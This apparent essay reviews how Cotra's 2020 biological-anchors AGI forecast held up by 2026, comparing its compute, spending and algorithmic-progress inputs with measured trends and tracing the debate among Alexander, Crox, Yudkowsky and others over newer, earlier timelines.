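By 2025, forecasters had five years of data to compare with the report's inputs. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* had already replaced the report's forecast of affordable computation with a projection based on data from over a hundred AI models, the oldest from 1952. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which measures progress in much the same way as Cotra's. When Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, he relied on Crox's work to explain why its forecast date was so late.

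The table combines figures from Crox and Astral Codex Ten with the growth rates that Cotra's assumptions imply. Each number is a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better methods.

| Yearly growth in | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 | Measured, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | fast until 2025, then 1.4 | about 1.9 | about 2.5 |
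| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | slow growth | 1.35–1.6 |
| Length of training runs | not counted | not counted | counted in the row below |
| Physical computation in the largest run | 1.9 after 2025 | about 1.9 | 3.6–5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4 | 1.3 | about 3 |
| Effective compute | about 2.5 | about 2.5 | 10.7–12 |

The measured totals differ because Alexander puts the growth in physical computation at 3.6-fold a year, while Crox puts it at four- to fivefold. Both put algorithmic progress at about threefold.

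### Spending, chips and longer training runs

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which Shah had thought was too high for so early a date. In the comments under his post, Crox cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, so a single run was a small part of the total. The report's assumptions imply a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives an estimate of more than 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5.

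One reader suggested that nobody could have foreseen the investment boom that followed ChatGPT. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra "miraculously got this part right" and predicted the size of 2025's top model almost exactly. He thought she had simply assumed that companies would soon raise their low spending on computation. Another reader admitted having doubted that cautious lenders would ever put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres.

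Cotra's forecast that spending on training runs would grow more slowly after 2025 already looks doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's spending on computation rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If one training run still took about 5% of a year's spending, as GPT-4.5 roughly did, Anthropic could be paying $2 billion for a run, compared with the report's forecast of $1.4 billion for 2026. This comparison is rough because the companies also spend heavily on running models for customers.

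The price of computation fell about as fast as Cotra expected. She forecast that it would halve every two and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar grows 35% a year, which means the price halves every 2.3 years, and Crox mentions growth estimates as high as 60%, depending on which years one compares. Cotra's hardware forecast was slightly pessimistic for these five years, though Barnett had thought it too optimistic.

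Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs. A developer can double the computation used to train a model by running the same chips for twice as long. Alexander thought the omission had probably seemed a reasonable simplification.

None of these trends can continue for long at the measured rates. Crox expected physical computation to keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for its next training data centres and about as much again to serve customers. Chip supply is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs have been. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than that for a while if they use a larger share of the chips or last longer.

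### From growth rates to dates

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Alexander describes the report as a forecast of when AI would cross the next twelve orders of magnitude, to 10³⁵ FLOP, which is a little above the medium-horizon median. If effective compute multiplies by a constant *g* each year, this takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years.

The forecast for effective compute was about 2.5-fold growth a year. At that rate the crossing takes 30.2 years, from 2020 to 2050, the report's median. Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but Alexander's explanation of his table gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical computation, before any gains from better methods. Astral Codex Ten also says that AI actually got 10.7 times better every year. The crossing takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold.

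The same formula shows roughly how much each error contributed:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rates for everything | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Measured physical computation, forecast algorithmic progress | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Forecast physical computation, measured algorithmic progress | 5.8 | 16 | 2036 |
| Measured rates for both | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

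Algorithmic progress was the larger error, though not by much. Crox says AI inputs grew five times faster than the model assumed, which is about right as a ratio of the yearly multiples (12 actual, 2.5 assumed). But these multiples compound, so inputs grew tenfold only about 2.7 times as fast as assumed.

Cotra's growth rates weren't constant, so these dates are approximate. Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones depends heavily on her limits on the gains from better methods. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed a 1,000-fold reduction by 2100. At threefold a year, researchers would reach that limit in a little over six years, by 2026. The median requirement would then stay at 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which nobody in her model can afford until the mid-2040s. By then, the requirement would have been close to that floor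 even at her original rate of progress. Changing the rate without raising the limit would therefore hardly change that anchor's median date. If the threefold rate applies to transformative AI at all, she underestimated how far methods could improve as well as how fast.

Crox's rerun of Davidson's model avoids some of this simplification. It estimates the date of full economic automation, when AI can do, at a competitive price, every task that people did in 2020, given up to a year to adapt it. The original model put this around 2040, and using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date to late 2034.

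Crox also lowered the computation required. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and that training one took the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP using 2022 methods. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% to 100% automation would take six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Extrapolating from 2.5%, Crox put the requirement at 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in the original model. This change on its own moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then assumed that growth would slow as costs rose. His central scenario gave 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035, with a mean of 2030.

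Alexander wrote that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, which leaves out the lower requirement. The lower requirement is the weaker half of the update because nobody had measured the 2.5% it relies on. Crox called that estimate hard to ground in data and said that using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the result substantially. His best evidence came from METR's tests of AI research engineering, in which the leading models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers given roughly four hours. Few people examined any of this at the time. One reader was puzzled that the post had a tenth as many votes as a recent fictional story about an AI takeover.

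### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

Cotra had little evidence about algorithmic progress in 2020. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to 1.7-fold progress a year. She also cited commercial software for solving optimisation problems, whose running time halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, or 1.9-fold progress a year. None of her evidence pointed to threefold progress a year. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate without slowing it down, the constant-growth formula would have given about 2044. Alexander made the same point to a reader who suspected she had chosen her inputs to get a respectable date.

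The rate also depends on the task. Alexander explains that later research found rates differing by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard tasks, where there is still a lot of room for improvement. He counts Hernandez and Brown's task of matching AlexNet as easy, and improving the best current models as hard.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three sources that seem to agree on the recent rate of algorithmic progress in language models. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei guessed that progress was fourfold a year, and a study of the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, found that it was about threefold. Because these are a historical estimate, an executive's guess and a calculation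 from prices, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among three measurements of the same thing.

Epoch AI's review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. One approach is to choose a level of ability and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less computation. There are often only a few such models, and some of the lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The other approach is to fit a statistical model of how ability depends on computation and time. One such study assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study's estimate. If he is right, Cotra's rate may not have been too slow.

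Benchmarks are another problem, because developers can train models to do well on them without making the models equally good at real work. The estimates also mostly leave out post-training, the later stage in which models now learn to reason through problems. Companies publish too little about how much computation they use for it.

A more direct approach is to train old and new designs side by side. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI considers the most direct evidence on this question, compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers used before transformers. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, about the size of GPT-3's training run, the gain would be more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year.

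This supports a rate well above Cotra's but below threefold. Most of the gain came from two innovations, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size with data, and both help more as training runs get larger. Researchers who measured rapid algorithmic progress may therefore have been measuring the effect of larger budgets on a few old ideas. If so, it is misleading to multiply physical computation by an independent rate of algorithmic progress, because better methods would bring smaller gains if training runs stopped growing.

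But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ depends on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. They also left out better data and post-training. A review by University of Chicago researchers, which one of them described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, supports the general idea. It found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and test, and that researchers couldn't simply have found them in small experiments and scaled them up.

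Better data may explain much of the rest. Developers now filter their training text carefully and have strong models write examples for weaker ones to learn from, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it can't directly reduce the computation needed to train the first model with a given level of ability, including the first transformative model.

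The same problem affects the highest recent estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, found that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had found a roughly threefold yearly fall between 2012 and 2023, but it covered only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A commenter on the MIRI paper thought the new figure was too high because later models were more likely to have trained for the benchmarks or seen the test questions. Later models also reason for longer before answering, which replaces computation during training with computation during use.

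Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold progress a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Even twofold progress a year, combined with the measured growth in physical computation, would cross the twelve orders of magnitude by about 2034. The evidence that the rate is higher than Cotra's is therefore fairly good, despite Whitfill's objection, but the figure of three is much less certain than it looks in a table.

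### The anchors and METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in about half of its attempts. This differs from the report's horizon length, which is roughly how long a model waits for feedback during training. A model that always received feedback within one second during training could still do a job that takes a person all day.

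In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, the longest at that point. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled predicting that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low and expected more than 100 hours by December. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would require the time horizon to double about every three months, whereas it had doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025.

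The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so these tasks could do little to distinguish it from a better model.

Cotra also wondered whether time horizons would still mean much once tasks took weeks. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can divide up a month's work. She thought most projects that take years are made up of many shorter tasks. If so, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by planning the work and giving parts to copies of itself. She doubted this would fully work, because team members benefit from understanding the whole project. A colleague at METR had suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead.

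In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used METR's results to judge the report's anchors. He considered the "seconds" anchor ruled out because AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and was approaching tasks that take a full day. He also doubted that transformative AI would need a horizon of years, since many employees of AI companies probably don't stay that long. His reasoning mixes up the two kinds of horizon. METR's results show what models can do after training, whereas the short-horizon anchor estimates how much computation it takes to train a transformative model if each lesson is short.

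The amount of computation used so far is a better test, though still a crude one. Crox's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for the best systems of late 2024 assumes the methods of 2022. With two more years of threefold annual progress, it is equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods of 2020. This is the lifetime anchor's median, but the world economy has not started growing ten times faster. The short-horizon median is another thousand times higher, so these systems are little evidence for or against that anchor. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon median in late 2027, the medium-horizon median in early 2031, the long-horizon median in 2034 and the evolution anchor's median in 2037. The last three dates depend on growth continuing at this rate after 2030, which Crox doubted.

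The choice of anchor matters less at the measured rate. The short-horizon and evolution medians are ten orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take 25 years to cover at the forecast rate but less than ten at the measured rate.

Horizon length may still matter for reasoning models. Developers now train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model often attempts a whole task before receiving feedback on whether it succeeded. Cotra worried about this kind of delayed feedback in 2020. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimated that such training is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than pre-training. The report's medium horizons are also 1,000 to 1,000,000 times longer than the one-second horizon of a language model. However, the commenter gave no source, and the match may be a coincidence.

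The post argues that much of the recent progress came from letting models reason for longer when they answer, which none of the report's inputs measure. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gave AI a one-time gain of about two years without changing the longer trend. On either view, a forecaster who tracked only training runs would have missed some of the improvement in METR's results.

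### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Newer forecasts tend to start from what AI can already do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) groups Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE with the report, because they set the amount of computation required in the same way. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, relies more on METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that these horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

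The largest change came in November, when METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. The investigation found that the company's AI had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year, and that AI's contribution to research was probably most of the reason the faster pace continued. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who had not worked on the investigation, called this the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

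Cotra argued that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training computation. If computation keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. She estimated two to three times. (With the measured rates of threefold and 3.6-fold, it comes to about 3.2.)
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
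3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months of faster progress the speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra thought a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year, with faster research producing better AI and better AI speeding up research again. Davidson had added this feedback to the report's model, but it had barely begun to affect the data that Crox used.

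METR withheld most of the evidence it found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the faster pace to AI, so outsiders can't check the central claim. The one measurement it published comes from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup was anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

Less than a week after Cotra's post, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would do better to rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Cotra's report gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030. These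 events aren't the same as transformative AI, but AI that could automate all white-collar work would come close.

Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to the few simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up figure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive they had, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026.

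## The critique's claims and the later argument over who was right

If AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027 or 2028, as several forecasters now expect, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late. But he never gave a date of his own, and he made other claims in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that are easier to check.

| Yudkowsky's claim in 2021 | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
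|---|---|
| The exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would be about as good as GPT-4 | Untestable so far |
| Mixture-of-experts probably won't go anywhere | Wrong |
| Methods from before the transformer couldn't match GPT-2 with only twice the computation | Right, on indirect evidence |
| The methods of 2006 couldn't play professional Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation | Probably right, but nobody has tried |
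| Developers will reach AGI by a route the report didn't model | Untestable as worded |
| Deep learning will still lead when AGI arrives only if AGI arrives early | Untestable until AGI arrives |
| People should plan on at most two years' warning | Untestable until AGI arrives |
| The 2050 median is too late | Very probably right |

### Larger models and reasoning models

Nobody has trained the brain-sized GPT that Yudkowsky had in mind. By the report's formula, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would take about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP to train, even if it got feedback every second. That is tens of thousands of times GPT-4.5's estimated training compute.

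If he meant that language models in general would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, he was wrong. They have improved enormously since OpenAI released it in March 2023. But besides making models larger, developers began using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering, so the models of 2026 don't show how far the original design would have improved through size alone. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* includes an estimate that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a little over twice as much as GPT-4 and less than GPT-4.5. The estimate is second-hand, taken from Anthropic's Claude, which credited Epoch AI. If it is right, OpenAI found a better use for its computation than another hundredfold increase in training.

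People disagree about whether reasoning models count as the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained one of its existing language models further by rewarding it mainly for correct answers. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training for its R1 reasoning models at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the language model they were built on. The gain was large and cheap, but the network was still a transformer trained by gradient descent.

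In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counted only two changes in the trends he looked at. The size of training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He didn't think the second change was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had predicted. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* called it "exactly the kind of thing" Yudkowsky had been talking about, while admitting that it felt like less of a break than the move to transformers. Developers had previously used extra computation mostly to train bigger models. With reasoning models, they could also use it to let a model think for longer, so the amount of training no longer determined performance in the way Cotra had assumed.

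Yudkowsky predicted "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way". Reasoning models use computing power differently, since much of it goes into producing each answer. But he never said how different an approach had to be, so either side can claim to have been right about this prediction.

### Mixture-of-experts and the tests on the past

Mixture-of-experts is now a standard technique. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each word fragment. OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 and Google's Gemini 2.5 use the technique too. Yudkowsky had mentioned it only as an example of how a new method might make Cotra's figures inaccurate.

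The mixture-of-experts technique didn't upset Cotra's estimates in the way Yudkowsky described. He had imagined engineers training slices of a brain separately, with fewer examples. DeepSeek trained all the parts of V3 together on 14.8 trillion word fragments, almost fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The technique reduces the computation for each example, a kind of saving that Cotra's yearly rate of algorithmic progress was meant to cover.

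Yudkowsky did better with his tests on past technology. By his reading of the report, a pre-transformer network should have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation. Later experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a much larger gap, even in training runs far smaller than GPT-2's, and the gap widened as the runs grew. The transformer in those experiments had some improvements that GPT-2 lacked, so the comparison is inexact, but a factor of two looks much too small. Cotra could still answer that her definition gave a research team several years to invent better methods.

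If the old methods needed far more than twice the computation, training methods for language models had been improving much faster than one halving of the required computation every two years. Yudkowsky had therefore found evidence against the input to the report's forecast that later turned out to be most wrong. In the dialogue, he had even singled out the halving rate as an adjustable number that might have produced a forecast of thirty years. But he used the tests to argue that a steady rate made no sense, and didn't suggest a faster one.

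### Was he right about the date for the right reasons?

Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's model would be wrong whether AGI came early, through known methods, or later, through undiscovered ones. Alexander read this in Astral Codex Ten as an argument for an earlier date. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or researchers would have decades to find something better and would probably find it before the 2050s. Deep learning seems to be succeeding quickly, so he judged the reasoning sound even though the new paradigm hasn't appeared.

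The argument leaves out the possibilities that deep learning might have worked with about as much compute as Cotra estimated, or might have stalled and left researchers searching for something better until after 2050. Yudkowsky had reasons to doubt both, but he gave no probabilities, so readers couldn't tell how much earlier than 2050 the median should be. He had also argued more for a new method than for the quick success of the existing one, and he suspected that larger GPTs would stall.

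Yudkowsky's prediction that there would be little warning may also fail. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI overtaking people in 2027. If that happens in 2027 or 2028, the scenario will have given roughly the right date more than two years ahead. He could fairly reply that many people predict dates and some are bound to be close.

In late 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) asked insiders to correct his account of Open Philanthropy's history in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In the discussion that followed, he called his critique "clearly correct in retrospect" and said the report's analysis had been obviously wrong at the time.

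One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wasn't convinced that Cotra's dates had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. The participant guessed that her 2050 median implied about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone. Yudkowsky had bet Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here" and that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. The participant generously read the tweet as a median of late 2028. On these figures, Yudkowsky's date will be closer than Cotra's if such an AI arrives before about 2042.

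Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He summarized his message to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late. Someone else thought that if the very early dates then in fashion turned out to be wrong, Cotra would deserve credit for resisting them. That was in December 2025, and the evidence since then has mostly favoured earlier dates.

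A similar argument took place under *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a 2025 post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Yudkowsky had commented that even other people could now see that a 2050 median was crazy. Oliver Habryka and others took his critique to imply a median of perhaps 2040. One reader pointed out that Cotra had given AGI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, and thought the difference between 25% and 50% was next to nothing in this field. The difference is real, since a 50% forecast gives twice as much probability to AGI arriving before 2040, but it is small for such a fierce argument. Yudkowsky would deserve much more credit for an arrival before 2030 if he had ever seriously stated a high probability of one.

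### Alexander's defence and the reply

Alexander's 2026 article on Astral Codex Ten defends most of the report. In 2020 he found it deeply unintuitive that progress would come from adding computation and that better methods could be treated as multiplying that computation. He now thinks both assumptions held up. He also thinks Cotra chose anchors that covered a sensible range and that "all of the weird hard parts went as well as possible".

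Alexander didn't think the strangest anchors mattered much, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. He thought a forecaster who kept only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would get nearly the same date. The report's figures roughly support this, since that medium-horizon anchor alone gives a median in the mid-to-late 2040s. He couldn't tell whether the extremes cancelled out because the method worked as intended or because Cotra was lucky.

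*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, posted on LessWrong on 15 February 2026, focuses more on whether the anchors mean anything than on how they average out. Cotra's approach resembles a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses to get an answer that is usually about right. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer should be off by a factor of a little under five. The author tested this by estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States from guesses about how often people buy cars, how long a sale takes and how many people a dealership employs. The estimate was off by a factor of ten, even though all these quantities are familiar.

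But if one of the guesses has no connection to reality, the answer can be wrong by any amount. Averaging several anchors helps only if the person choosing them understands the subject well enough to choose sensible ones. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this sort of analysis is acceptable for comparing charities that distribute malaria nets or treat worm infections, where the questions are familiar, but not for AGI, where nobody knew which possibilities to consider.

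The author's main example was the evolution anchor. More than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems had no bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander had admired the calculation, but the author thought Cotra should have seen from the result that the number was meaningless. The author also thought that balancing it with a very low anchor did not help, and compared this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth from a range whose low end depends on the return of Christ and whose high end depends on aliens sharing their technology. A prime minister who learned this would start to doubt the rest of the forecast too.

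The author admits that the comparison is exaggerated. It is a reasonable complaint about how Cotra chose her anchors, but the anchors didn't make her date so late. At the measured growth in effective compute, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by about a year. An error in the growth rate matters much more because it compounds every year, and it accounts for most of the gap between 2050 and the early 2030s. The worst error, which was in an ordinary measurement of computer programs, attracted less ridicule than the guesses that came from biology.

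The author's "final score" was that Cotra's forecast was bad, Yudkowsky's was much better, and the report had probably made effective altruists' policies worse. A commenter agreed and complained that people still found a 169-page report more impressive than a dialogue, even after the report had turned out wrong. The commenter retold the story of a retired engineer who fixes a factory's machine with one chalk mark, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter thought that producing a long report was the $5 part. Another commenter replied that Cotra's mistake did not undermine her method, because the many orders of magnitude in ordinary training still mattered far more than reasoning at length.

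### A guess that could belong to any year

The most damaging objection to the method came from David Schneider-Joseph, one of Alexander's readers, in a comment relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that human designs were about two and a half orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Her evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of AI in 2020, so someone making them twenty years earlier or later would have got much the same answer.

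Alexander had never heard this point and asked whether everyone had missed it, but others had partly noticed it. Cotra had told Filan in 2021 that a forecaster in 1950 might have centred the estimate on the same value, and a commenter on the draft had suggested repeating the exercise for earlier years. In the 2025 discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a defender of the report agreed that this part was "kind of a crazy argument". The argument assumes that human inventions fall short of natural ones by about the same amount in very different fields. The defender wanted someone to compare more inventions, repeat the comparison for 2000 or 1950, and explain why the gap should be similar across fields.

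The report's conclusions depend on which year the guess describes, because the model lowers the compute requirement as algorithms improve from that year onwards. Twenty years of progress reduces the requirement by a factor of between 100 and 1,000 at Cotra's rates, and by more than three billion at the measured rate of threefold a year. Progress may not have been that fast for twenty years, but the choice of year matters more the faster progress is, and the guess could belong to almost any year. Using a faster rate therefore makes the model's starting point harder to defend, even though it brings the model's date close to current forecasts.

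### Correction or hindsight?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the report's history a "white pill for forecasting", meaning grounds for optimism. He argued that the model, with two inputs corrected, would have given a forecast that still looked impressive six years later. Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of claim in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He predicted that in 2040 somebody would look back and say that everything since 2020 had happened on trend, but that nobody could know in advance which trend that person would choose.

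Cotra had already named effective compute as the thing to measure, though, so Alexander didn't choose his trend in hindsight. She had also said that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Crox took the new values from Epoch AI's data. Cotra's spending forecast was also within a factor of three, without any correction. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million. Her forecast was much closer than the one superforecasters made two years later. According to a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

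The date of 2030 is less well supported. Alexander trusted it because it "matches the current vibes", but current opinion is itself a forecast, and many of the people who hold it use models descended from Cotra's. The correction also requires choosing a rate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold a year, and a limit on the total gains. Before most of this data existed, other people had put their own inputs into much the same equations and got medians from 2036 to 2090.

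Yudkowsky raised this problem in the 2025 discussion. Someone, apparently Kokotajlo, recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to a value that seemed more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if people could get 2030 or 2050 equally well, they didn't admit that they started with an intuition and chose the inputs afterwards. The other person replied that using the model had changed their intuitions, but accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. They said that intuition still played "a central role" and that the model was a way to express and refine it.

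This is a good defence of the spreadsheet as an aid to thinking. It also supports much of Yudkowsky's point about the date, since the model produced 2030 when used by someone whose other judgments pointed there. To vindicate the method, the corrected model would have to predict something that hasn't happened yet. Crox's conservative scenario puts full automation of the economy in 2035. If the measured trends continue until then and AI still can't do most human work, the model will have failed despite good inputs.

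Yudkowsky's admirers face the same difficulty, because "a different approach" and "well before 2050" are both loose terms. Yudkowsky himself warned in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* about rules with loose terms that people can reinterpret once they know the outcome.

Readers of *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* argued about whether the report's error should have been obvious in 2020. One reader, who had thought about these questions before 2020 and hadn't found the answer obvious, was willing to give Yudkowsky credit for a correct prediction, but no extra credit for saying afterwards that everyone should have seen it. Other readers defended him by comparing the error to one in a published mathematical proof. If a counterexample turns up years later and mathematicians then find a faulty step that a careful reader could have spotted all along, they argued, it makes sense to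 ask why nobody did.

The example fits Schneider-Joseph's objection well, because anyone could have noticed in 2020 that kidneys and solar panels are weak evidence about a particular year of AI research. It doesn't fit algorithmic progress, because even a perfect reading of the evidence available in 2020 would have given a rate well below threefold a year.

### Did social pressure push the date back?

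Under Alexander's article on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter suggested that "social pressures and vibes" had more or less settled the report's conclusion before Cotra chose her inputs, and that if she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, some other number would have changed to keep the date respectable. The commenter accused her only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty. Yudkowsky had offered a similar explanation under Shlegeris's post, saying that moderates are selected for believing "nice-sounding moderate things".

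As evidence, the commenter cited Cotra's later revision, which moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she said it came mainly from thinking and conversation. Joe Carlsmith had also raised his estimate of the risk from AI from an initial figure of about 5%. Both revisions came before ChatGPT and before the largest shift in opinion.

Alexander replied that looking into the report had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had found only one directly relevant study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose a different number. He added that even if she had adjusted that study's rate upwards instead of downwards, her date would still have been much too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five other changes that brought the date forward, so she had plenty of freedom elsewhere.

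That shows Cotra could have reached an earlier date, but it doesn't show that pressure stopped her. Her decision to slow the measured rate of algorithmic progress made her date about six years later, since the unadjusted rate gives around 2044. The clearest sign of caution is her final adjustment towards later dates, which she made partly because she felt that anyone predicting so large a change had a burden of proof. A burden of proof is a social standard as well as a logical one, and applying it moved her forecast away from what now looks like the right answer.

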